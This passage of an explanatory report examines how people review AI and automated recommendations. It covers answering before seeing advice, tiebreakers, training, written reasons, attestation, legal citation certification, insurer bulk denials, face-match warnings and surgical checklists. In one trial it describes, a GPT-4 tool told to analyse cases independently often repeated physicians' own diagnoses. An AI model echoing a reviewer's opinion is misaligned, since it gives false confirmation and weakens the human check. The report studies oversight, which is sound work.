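Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering first gave no overall benefit. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first.

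That gap isn't strong evidence that answering first does harm. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied a lot. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval for the difference in the last block of about 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. Still, a moderate benefit is unlikely in that block, where the technique should have helped most.

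The participants who answered first examined the case and often got it right, as intended. Their first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the earlier ones, but their final answers were worse than their first ones because some people switched to the AI's recommendation. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so anyone who switched gave up a right answer.

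The participants seem to have doubted themselves more than the AI. Those who answered first lost confidence in their unaided answers over the session, although their accuracy didn't fall, and they lost this confidence sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to take each disagreement as a sign of their own error. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

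Experienced doctors might have held more firmly to their answers. Of the participants, 37.5% were final-year medical students, and nearly half reported no professional experience. Experience made no difference to the results within this sample, but only 11 of the 48 participants were experienced physicians. A real AI would also rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. The mismatched sound and picture make it unclear which of the two problems caused the results in the last block.

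The experiment also provides little evidence about confidence signals, because the AI displayed only "normal" or "abnormal". If it had shown confidence that fell along with its accuracy, participants might have had a reason to keep their own answers. Schlicker and colleagues recommend uncertainty indicators for this purpose but didn't test any.

Other experiments that did show confidence suggest that having reviewers answer first wouldn't solve the problem alone. In the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, everyone answered first and saw a confidence label, but some people still abandoned correct answers when the AI was wrong and the label showed high confidence. Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors diagnose patients with help from an AI that displayed well-calibrated confidence. The doctors also answered first, but they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was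 high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

### When the AI is better than the reviewer

In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), the AI was better than the doctors, whereas the AI in Schlicker's study became much worse than the participants. The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five physicians to one of two ways of working with a customised version of GPT-4. Seventy physicians each worked on up to six written cases, listing possible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and next steps.

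Physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% after. Those who could use the AI from the start scored 85%. The 3-point difference in final scores wasn't statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points against it. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care, physicians who had the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher, which was significant.

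The AI alone scored 87%, so these physicians lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. A design that makes people more attached to their own answers suits that situation poorly. Still, the AI sometimes misled the physicians. When they answered first, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%.

Answering first had another, less obvious drawback. Physicians pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and although the researchers had instructed it to analyse the patient independently before considering those answers, it didn't do so reliably. In a sample of 29 cases from each workflow, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them. When it hadn't, its lists for the same cases matched a physician's three diagnoses only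 3% of the time.

An AI that repeats the reviewer's opinion can't correct it, and its agreement may make her more confident for no good reason. The AI's confidence score may also become less reliable if it rises because the reviewer suggested the answer. A developer can prevent this by recording the reviewer's first answer where the AI can't access it.

Answering first added a modest amount of time. Physicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when they had the AI from the start. The difference became statistically significant, and grew to 92 seconds, only when the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. On tasks that take a person a few seconds, such as approving a command, answering first would add proportionately more time.

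### Asking questions and separating the decisions

Another form of cognitive forcing has the AI ask the reviewer questions about its suggestion. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people were more likely to follow right advice and less likely to follow wrong advice when the AI asked such questions than in a phase without them. Even with the questions, they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. The phase with questions always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

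*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes keeping the person's first answer but removing the step where they decide whether to abandon it. The person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, another person breaks the tie.

For a yes-or-no question, if the person, the AI and the tiebreaker make their mistakes independently, the accuracy of this arrangement is:

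accuracy = h × a + [h × (1 − a) + a × (1 − h)] × t

Here h is the person's accuracy, a is the AI's and t is the tiebreaker's. The first part covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The part in square brackets is the share of cases where they disagree.

Suppose both people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. The first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases and disagree in 38%. The second person breaks the tie and gets 70% of those cases right, which adds 26.6 points and brings the total to 82.6%. That is slightly better than the AI alone, but it requires a second person for more than a third of cases. If both people only guess, the total falls to 65%, below the AI's 80%. If all three tend to err on the same cases, as radiologists and software may, this calculation no longer holds and the gain can disappear.

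The researchers found that this method beat giving people the AI's advice, except when people were no more accurate than chance. The finding held for explainable AI advice, in a comparison that drew on more than 50,000 human choices. Much of the advantage came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. Tiebreakers often sided with the AI in those cases, whereas people given the AI's correct advice didn't change their minds often enough when they disagreed with it.

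This supports one argument for deciding first, that an independent human opinion has value. It also suggests that the person who formed that opinion may not be the best one to weigh it against the AI's. Schlicker's participants gave up their answers too easily, while other people hold on to theirs too stubbornly, so telling everyone to trust themselves more, or less, would not fix both problems.

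### Training

Organisations can also train reviewers to expect errors instead of interrupting them at every case. Training adds no time to the review, but it depends on reviewers remembering the lesson at the right moment.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. The other group's advice had no such errors. Diagnostic accuracy averaged about 73% in the first group and 85% in the second.

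The researchers concluded that even trained physicians are prone to automation bias. Laura Zwaan and colleagues replied that the result shows the effect of bad information more than automation bias. Their objection is largely right, because a physician who sensibly gives some weight to a usually reliable source will make more mistakes when that source is wrong, whether it is a chatbot, a colleague or a laboratory report. To show a bias towards machines, a trial would have to give physicians the same wrong advice from different sources, or show that they followed the advice more often than its general reliability justified.

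The comparison group received good advice, which may have raised its accuracy, so part of the 12-point gap could reflect that help rather than harm from the errors. A third group without any AI would have separated the two effects. The distinction matters less for patients, since a wrong diagnosis is equally harmful whatever its cause.

The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every physician in it had been trained. A test of training would randomise who receives it, give everyone the same mix of right and wrong advice, and check whether trained reviewers reject more of the wrong advice without also rejecting more of the right advice. The nearest equivalent is the second experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, in which people who learned that an AI's confidence was miscalibrated rejected more of its good advice and did not improve significantly.

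## Written reasons, attestation and sign-off

Organisations can also require reviewers to record a reason for each decision, an attestation (a signed or recorded statement that a review took place), or a sign-off, in which the reviewer accepts responsibility for the result. A single signature often covers all three, although each could change reviewers' behaviour in a different way.

| Requirement | How it could improve a decision | How a reviewer can meet it without reviewing |
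|---|---|---|
| Give a reason | She thinks harder because others may read it, or drops a choice she can't defend | She picks a stock phrase or invents a reason after deciding |
| State that she reviewed the case | She doesn't want to sign something false | She ticks the box out of habit, or counts a glance as a review |
| Accept responsibility | She fears blame for a bad result | She signs and hopes that nobody finds the errors |

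Fear of blame can also make decisions worse if a reviewer accepts advice she doubts because deferring to the AI feels safer. Most of the research on these requirements comes from medicine, aviation and law, and little of it involves AI.

### Reasons that colleagues can read

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for respiratory infections that antibiotics can't cure. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the protocol for a large US trial, points out that many earlier efforts assumed doctors didn't know the guidelines. More education will achieve little if they already know them. The researchers tested three other approaches: asking doctors for a written reason ("accountable justification"), suggesting alternative treatments, and comparing doctors with their peers. They randomly assigned each medical practice to receive none, some or all of these.

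*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes how accountable justification worked in a pilot of the trial. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections, an alert summarised the guidelines and asked the doctor to justify the order in their own words. It warned that the text would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the doctor left the box empty, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." A doctor who cancelled the order didn't have to write anything.

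Meeker and colleagues published the results of the main trial in 2016. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review, reports that inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with accountable justification than in the control practices (95% interval 2.9 to 9.1 points).

The pilot shows why the control practices matter. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell and colleagues, 2016), antibiotic prescribing for infections that didn't call for it fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year, but none of the three approaches had a significant effect on that rate. All the doctors had completed an educational module beforehand, and something other than the written reasons may have caused most of the fall. Without a comparison group, a clinic that had introduced written reasons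 would have credited them with the whole drop. The pilot was also small, and the review gives its odds ratio as 0.98, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29, so it could have missed a large effect in either direction.

In the trial of a nearly hard stop for warfarin, dropping an order could have been the wrong decision. Meeker's result is easier to interpret because the researchers counted only prescriptions for diagnoses that don't warrant antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions meant better decisions. In the pilot, prescribing for all respiratory infections together also fell, from 38.7% to 24.2%. Some doctors might have recorded a different diagnosis to avoid the alert, but doing this on a large scale wouldn't have produced that fall.

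The trial measured prescriptions, so it can't show whether the written reasons were good. Accountable justification may have worked mainly because cancelling an order was easier than writing a reason for colleagues to read. If so, it changed decisions without making doctors examine the patient more carefully.

The alert made only one choice harder, and that choice was already against the guidelines. Software that demands a reason only when reviewers reject an AI's answer would push them towards accepting it, even when it is wrong. Demanding a reason only for acceptance would push them towards rejecting it. A designer who can't tell in advance which choice is likely to be wrong could ask for a reason in both cases, or only when the AI's confidence is low.

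### Reasons that nobody reads

Prescribing software often asks doctors why they are overriding a drug-safety alert, and many of the answers are uninformative. In the Saudi hospitals covered by *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, staff often gave no reason. For 43.3% of overrides, they chose "physician approved override" from a menu, which only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert. They typed their own explanation for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

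Elsewhere, doctors have mostly chosen more sensible phrases, as in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers 6,551 overrides in one hospital in 2000. In 33.0% of cases, doctors said they would monitor the patient; in 27.1%, that they would adjust the dose; and in 25.7%, that the patient had already tolerated the combination. In 13%, they gave no reason.

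At the primary care practices studied in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors chose "other" as the reason for 98 of 496 overrides but typed an explanation for only 18. The most common explanation was that another clinician had recommended the drug.

A stock phrase can still be true. A patient who has taken two drugs together for years without trouble may well be able to continue, and the doctor shouldn't have to explain that at length. If the reason given is "will monitor", the hospital could check whether the doctor later ordered the necessary blood test, which would be more informative than the menu entry.

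In the antibiotic trial, by contrast, doctors knew that colleagues could read their reasons, and leaving the box empty put an embarrassing sentence in the record. The antibiotic alert also covered a narrow set of diagnoses, while the Saudi software raised millions of alerts. Any of these differences could explain why the antibiotic trial's requirement changed decisions while the others often produced filler. To separate them, a hospital would have to show doctors the same alert and randomise whether colleagues could see the reason.

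Language models make this problem worse because a reviewer can have one write a plausible reason in seconds. A well-written explanation is therefore now weaker evidence that the reviewer thought about the decision, particularly if the AI that gave the advice also drafted the reason for accepting it.

### Accountability for being right

People may also review more carefully when they expect to answer for the outcome, even if they don't have to write anything. Psychologists tested this on simulated flight tasks in the 1990s. They used "automation bias" for both commission errors, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it.

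In an experiment described in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students tracked a target and watched gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events. The aid didn't announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while those without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students knew that the instruments were always accurate and that the aid wasn't, but they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

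Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, then tested whether accountability reduced such errors. Participants made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both concern whether people get things right, whereas a manager who checks only that every form is signed, or that reviewers clear enough cases in an hour, is holding reviewers accountable for something else.

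The effect did not carry over to professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them.

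The researcher's instruction may add little because pilots already feel responsible for the aircraft. However, the link between feeling accountable and making fewer errors came from a later analysis of the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. Wilkins notes in an Arizona State University thesis that surprisingly little research has been done on accountability when people work with automation. For now, the students' results are a reason to try holding reviewers accountable for accuracy, but this may do little for experienced reviewers.

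### Signing a statement of honesty

An attestation is useful only if people are reluctant to sign something false. For several years, a famous result suggested that organisations could increase this reluctance by moving the signature to the top of the form.

Shu, Mazar and colleagues argued in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (2012) that a signature at the end of a form comes too late, because people have already decided whether to lie. In two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, people reported their earnings from a task and their travel expenses on a mock tax form, and the researchers paid them based on these reports. The researchers secretly knew how well each person had done on the task. Fewer people cheated when they signed the statement of truthfulness before filling in the form.

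The paper also reported a field experiment in which 13,488 car insurance customers stated their odometer readings. Collins points out in *A default of disbelief* that customers who signed first reported driving about 2,428 miles (10.25%) more than those who signed last. This looked like greater honesty, because customers have a reason to report too few miles if the insurer charges more for heavy use. Governments around the world spent time and money applying the idea.

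*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new studies with 5,794 people in total. Participants could earn more by exaggerating their dice rolls or claiming to have solved word puzzles that had no solution. Signing first made no detectable difference in any study. One study repeated the original 2012 tax-form experiment with 1,235 people. Signing first had lowered the performance people claimed by about one standard deviation in the original, but the difference was only 0.04 standard deviations in the repeat.

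All five people who wrote the 2012 paper also co-wrote the 2020 one, and they now doubted the insurance data as well. Before anyone signed, customers' cars in the sign-last group had already gone an average of 75,035 miles, compared with 59,693 in the sign-first group. Random assignment would almost never produce a gap that big between groups of this size. The journal retracted the 2012 paper on 13 September 2021 (Mazar 2023, *Living #100*), after outside researchers had published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data.

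The failed replications tested whether it matters where people sign, so they don't show that signing is useless. Kristal and colleagues stress that they didn't have enough evidence to compare signing with not signing. Two experiments had found no difference between signing at the end and not signing, while an unpublished one had found that people cheated less when they signed first than when they didn't sign. Some other laboratory studies have found that people cheat less after making an honesty pledge.

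Even a reliable honesty pledge would solve only part of the problem with reviews. The people in these experiments knew the truth and could choose to lie about it, but a reviewer who skims an AI's answer may sincerely believe that she has checked it. She could sign the statement in good faith, and the pledge would not help her find any errors she had missed.

### Lawyers who certify their citations

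Courts have become a large natural test of attestation. Language models sometimes invent court cases, and some lawyers have cited these cases in documents they signed. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge penalised two lawyers in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Some judges and courts then began requiring people to disclose their use of AI or certify that they had checked its work.

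In Florida, several local courts had adopted different versions of this requirement. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, replaced them with one statewide rule from 15 June. Anyone who signs a court filing, with or without a law degree, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". A judge can respond to a false statement with a reprimand, costs or dismissal of the case. Local courts may no longer require their own AI disclosures or certificates.

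Signers in Florida already had to state that they had read the document and that, to the best of their knowledge, there were good grounds to support it. The new statement is easier to check, because anyone can look up whether a case exists but not whether a lawyer read a brief carefully. Organisations that review other AI output could likewise ask reviewers to attest to a fact that an auditor can verify, such as "the dose matches the patient's latest weight", instead of a general "I have reviewed this."

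Other courts have been less keen on certification. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule but declined to adopt it. After misconduct by one firm's lawyers, the Ninth Circuit required the firm to provide certification for two years. Lawyers in federal courts are already responsible for what they sign, so certification mostly restates an existing duty.

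The penalties may be too small and uncertain to change habits. Vaquill AI examined 587 American entries involving lawyers in a public database of such cases. Only 158 had a dollar penalty or fee award above $1, with a median of $3,000, and 116 had a professional sanction. If, hypothetically, one in 50 lawyers who filed an unchecked invented case had to pay $3,000, the expected cost would be $60 per filing, probably less than the value of the time needed to check the citations. Public embarrassment and the risk of suspension may deter lawyers more than the money.

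A lawyer may also see no need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found errors of this kind in 17% to 33% of answers from specialised legal research tools, which look up real documents before responding. Someone who trusts such a tool could sign the certificate in good faith.

### What the count of invented citations can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the database that most people cite. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions worldwide at the end of December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported a total of 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

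The number of new cases has been falling, and it is more informative than a running total, which can only rise. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had recorded 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the whole quarter.

The latest figures will probably go up as more decisions reach the database. The quarterly counts for 2026 total 1,390, leaving 944 decisions from earlier years. That is about 230 more than Bloomberg Government reported in December, so many older decisions seem to have entered the database late.

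Vaquill AI's yearly count of entries for American lawyers is still rising, from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. These counts can't show that certification has failed.

The number of briefs with invented cases can rise even as lawyers become more careful, partly because far more lawyers now use AI. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and 2% contain an invented case. If they file 3,000 the next year and only 1% contain one, the number of bad briefs rises from 20 to 30.

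Detection can also improve. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases, and software can check citations automatically. If they catch 60% of bad briefs instead of 20%, the count triples without any change in what lawyers file. The UNC Law Library notes that the public sees only errors that someone caught and a court reported.

Many of the cases also involve people without lawyers. In the United States, they account for 885 of the 1,492 entries that Vaquill AI counted. In the United Kingdom, they account for 64% of the 100 confirmed or suspected entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), while 18% involve lawyers. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors. Where certification rules apply only to lawyers, mistakes by people without lawyers are not failures of those rules.

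The recent fall in new cases doesn't show that certification works, either. Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI models and tools. Better models may also make subtler mistakes that judges are less likely to notice, such as citing a real case for a point it doesn't support.

Lawyers had signed many of the filings in the database, so a signature doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the citations. The database can't be used to count the invented cases that lawyers removed because they knew they would have to sign. To estimate that number, researchers could draw random samples of filings from courts with and without a certification rule, before and after it took effect, and look up every citation. The Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers free tools for checking citations against court records.

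### Doctors who sign denials in bulk

Many American states require a doctor to review an insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The doctor's sign-off is meant to protect patients from automatic denials. In 2023, journalists reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, were signing such denials almost instantly.

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") uses a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts each test or treatment, and flags claims that don't match. The system is closer to a fixed rule than to modern AI, but a doctor who approves its denials is in the same position as someone reviewing an AI's recommendations.

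For *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum drew on internal records and interviews with former employees. According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests through the system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who described approving 50 denials in ten seconds.

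Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He also said that the system only identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would take many more doctors. According to ProPublica, Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. The scorecard, as described, measured speed, whereas the students in the automation experiment made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy.

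Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine tests, and that a denial doesn't stop anyone from getting care because the review happens after the care is given. Muney said he had helped build a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. That company said its technology allows fast decisions that comply with the law, but didn't directly say whether it uses a system like Cigna's.

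Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which each side sets out its case, the patients allege "superficial rubber-stamping by physicians." Cigna replies that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic claim information, and approved the denial only if they agreed with it.

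The court hasn't decided who is right. In March 2025, the judge dismissed the patients' claim for denied benefits because they hadn't alleged enough facts to support it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to its members and violated California's unfair competition law. A ruling at this stage decides only whether a claim is legally plausible, as Courthouse News explains. In August 2026, the two sides were still taking testimony and agreed in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the patients would ask by 29 October to represent a wider class.

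If the 1.2-second figure is accurate, the doctors can't have read even the few items that Cigna lists. The sign-off would then not have been a review, but the denials could still have been correct. A missing or wrong diagnosis code may be a good reason to refuse payment, and a simple rule can find it without a doctor. To learn how many denials were wrong, independent doctors would have to check a random sample against the patients' records.

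A rule can fail to catch a mistaken denial. In one case, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the patient's file and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

Appeals can't show how common such mistakes are, because few patients file them. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Rodgers, a member of Congress, wrote in a letter to Cigna, which ProPublica later reported on, that about 80% of appeals against a different kind of denial succeeded. She suggested that if PxDx denials were similar, many patients were paying bills that their insurance should have covered. But people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the success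 rate would probably be much lower if every denial were appealed.

### Face matches that are only a lead

Police who use face recognition sometimes get a written warning that a match is only a lead and that they need other evidence before arresting anyone. The warning leaves the decision, and the responsibility for it, with the investigator. Kashmir Hill's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) describes how such a warning failed to prevent a wrongful arrest in Detroit. Software had matched a blurry image of a shoplifter to Robert Williams's driving licence photo. The report sent to detectives stated in bold capitals that it was neither a positive identification nor probable cause for an arrest.

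The detectives sought confirmation by putting Williams's photo in a line-up and showing it to a security contractor, who picked him out. But she hadn't seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video that the software had used, so her answer added little independent evidence. Similarly, a radiologist and an AI may both respond to the same shadow on an X-ray. Police arrested Williams, who was innocent, and held him overnight. Prosecutors later dropped the case and apologised.

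One case can't show how often investigators ignore such warnings, and the detectives here may have believed they had complied. The warning required more evidence but didn't define what would count. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest people based on a face match alone or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

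## Checklists

The police report on Robert Williams's face match left the Detroit detectives to decide what further evidence would count. A checklist could have required a specific step before an arrest, such as finding out where he was on the day of the theft.

A checklist prompts a reviewer to take a step at a fixed moment, whether or not anything looks wrong. Confidence scores and monitor alerts help only when the software detects a problem. If an AI is wrong with 99% confidence, no flag appears, but a reviewer with a checklist still follows the usual steps. She also follows them for every correct answer, so a long list takes a lot of time, and its items can become as familiar as a permission prompt.

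Some checklist items name an action, such as "Read the name on the patient's wristband aloud." Others are boxes to tick once something has been done, such as "Patient identity checked." A colleague can hear whether a nurse reads the name aloud. A ticked box looks the same whether the nurse read the wristband, recognised the patient or did nothing, so it has the same weakness as a signed statement that a review took place.

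### The surgical safety checklist

Most of what researchers know about checklists in medicine comes from surgery without AI. In 2008, the World Health Organization introduced a checklist for operations. The surgical team stops to go through the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Before the incision, for example, team members introduce themselves by name and role, and the surgeon says how much blood the patient may lose.

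*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the 19-item list in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the list and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell by nearly half and complications by more than a third.

Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks, and from July 2010 Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations in a three-month period before adoption with a similar number afterwards. Neither the province as a whole nor any of the 101 hospitals had a statistically significant fall in deaths.

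*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals in 2009 and 2010. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart, in random order. This "stepped" design compares specialties that have started using the checklist with those still waiting, which helps separate the checklist's effect from changes that affect all the specialties at once.

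| Study | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide | 1.5% → 0.8% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
| 101 Ontario hospitals | 0.71% → 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% → 3.82% (not significant) |
| Two Norwegian hospitals | 1.6% → 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% → 12.4% |

The studies defined complications differently, so changes in their complication rates are more comparable than the rates themselves. Haugen and colleagues' headline complication rate after adoption was 11.5%, but that covers only operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. The 12.4% in the table covers every operation after adoption.

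### Why the results differ

The surgeon Atul Gawande helped develop the checklist and co-wrote the 2009 study. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, he argues that the Ontario study was too small to show whether its 9% fall in deaths was real. He points out that many of the operations carry almost no risk of death, and that a fifth were eye operations.

His argument about low statistical power holds for a small benefit. The published death rates imply a 95% interval from roughly 17% fewer deaths to 1% more, and a real 9% fall would mean about 60 fewer deaths in three months. But the same interval rules out a fall close to the 2009 study's halving of deaths. For complications, The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* gives an odds ratio of 0.97, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.03, so low statistical power can't explain the failure to find a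 fall of a third.

Gawande's other explanation is that many Ontario teams weren't really using the checklist, because the province's programme didn't include team training or adapt the list to each hospital. He contrasts this with a US Veterans Administration programme that trained teams for a day and reduced deaths by 18% across 74 hospitals, compared with controls.

South Carolina's programme was also thorough. According to Harvard University, it had 12 steps, which included tailoring the checklist to each hospital, trying it on a small scale, and observing and coaching the teams. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 in the 14 hospitals that finished the programme. Before it began, death rates had followed the same trend in these hospitals as in the others. But hospitals that volunteer for such a programme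 and finish it may also be improving in other ways.

Adding training to a checklist doesn't guarantee better outcomes. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study of 6,935 cases that tested a programme combining the checklist with team training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate went from 0.9% to 1.0%, though a study of that size could easily miss an 18% reduction. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%.

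Poor implementation is too convenient an explanation if people offer it only after a disappointing result. To test it, researchers would have to rate each hospital's use of the checklist before looking at its patients' outcomes.

Urbach and colleagues think the early studies overstated the benefit. In a before-and-after study, surgery may have been getting safer even without the checklist. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year for this reason, and argue that a trend could hardly produce such a large change in that time. The Norwegian trial guards better against mistaking a trend for an effect of the checklist. After adjustment for time and differences between patients, the odds of a complication were still 1.84 times as high without the checklist (95% interval 1.27 to 2.65).

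Even in Norway, the checklist may not explain the whole fall in complications. After adoption, teams completed only part of the checklist, or none of it, in 820 operations. The published figures imply a complication rate of about 15% in those operations, well below the earlier 19.9%. Partial use may have helped, but the mix of operations had also changed. Orthopaedic surgery made up 33% of operations in the comparison group and 55% in the checklist group.

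Comparing completed with incomplete checklists can also introduce bias. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* cites a study in which the odds of death fell by more than half when teams completed the checklist but did not fall when they left it incomplete. Urbach and colleagues point out that teams most often skip the checklist for high-risk patients, such as those who need emergency surgery, who are more likely to die whether or not the checklist is completed. The same bias could arise with AI if reviewers completed their checklists mainly on easy cases.

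At one lower-income hospital studied by Haynes and colleagues, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96% after it introduced a checklist, and infections at the site of the operation fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist plausibly helped there by getting staff to do something they had often omitted.

At one high-income hospital, however, staff carried out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. None of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before the study, so better teamwork could be the reason. Something unrelated to the checklist could also have caused the fall.

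Ontario may have had less to gain from the checklist. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality notes that Ontario's risks before adopting it were already similar to those earlier studies had found after adoption. Urbach and colleagues add that North American hospitals had long required many of the checklist's items, such as marking the surgical site. A checklist probably helps most when it gets people to take a useful step they have been skipping. Its average effect in well-run hospitals is probably much smaller than the 2009 results suggest.

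### Recorded and observed completion

Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations in the first half of 2013. Lucian Leape doubted such figures in an editorial accompanying the Ontario study. If a hospital requires a checklist, he wrote, "the person responsible for documentation will ensure that all boxes are ticked." Gawande wrote that British hospitals reported almost universal adoption, while observers saw teams follow the critical elements in only 9% of cases.

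In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared checklist records with video of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital, where a nurse ticked off a 28-item version of the checklist on a computer. On average, the records showed 89% of items as complete, but on the video staff said only 47% of them aloud at the right time.

| Item | Complete in the record | Spoken at the right time on video |
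|---|---|---|
| Confirm the procedure before incision | 100% | 100% |
| Surgeon reviews critical events | 91% | 69% |
| Anaesthesia staff review critical events | 89% | 22% |
| Team members introduce themselves | 96% | 7% |
| Discuss the risk of major blood loss | 69% | 4% |
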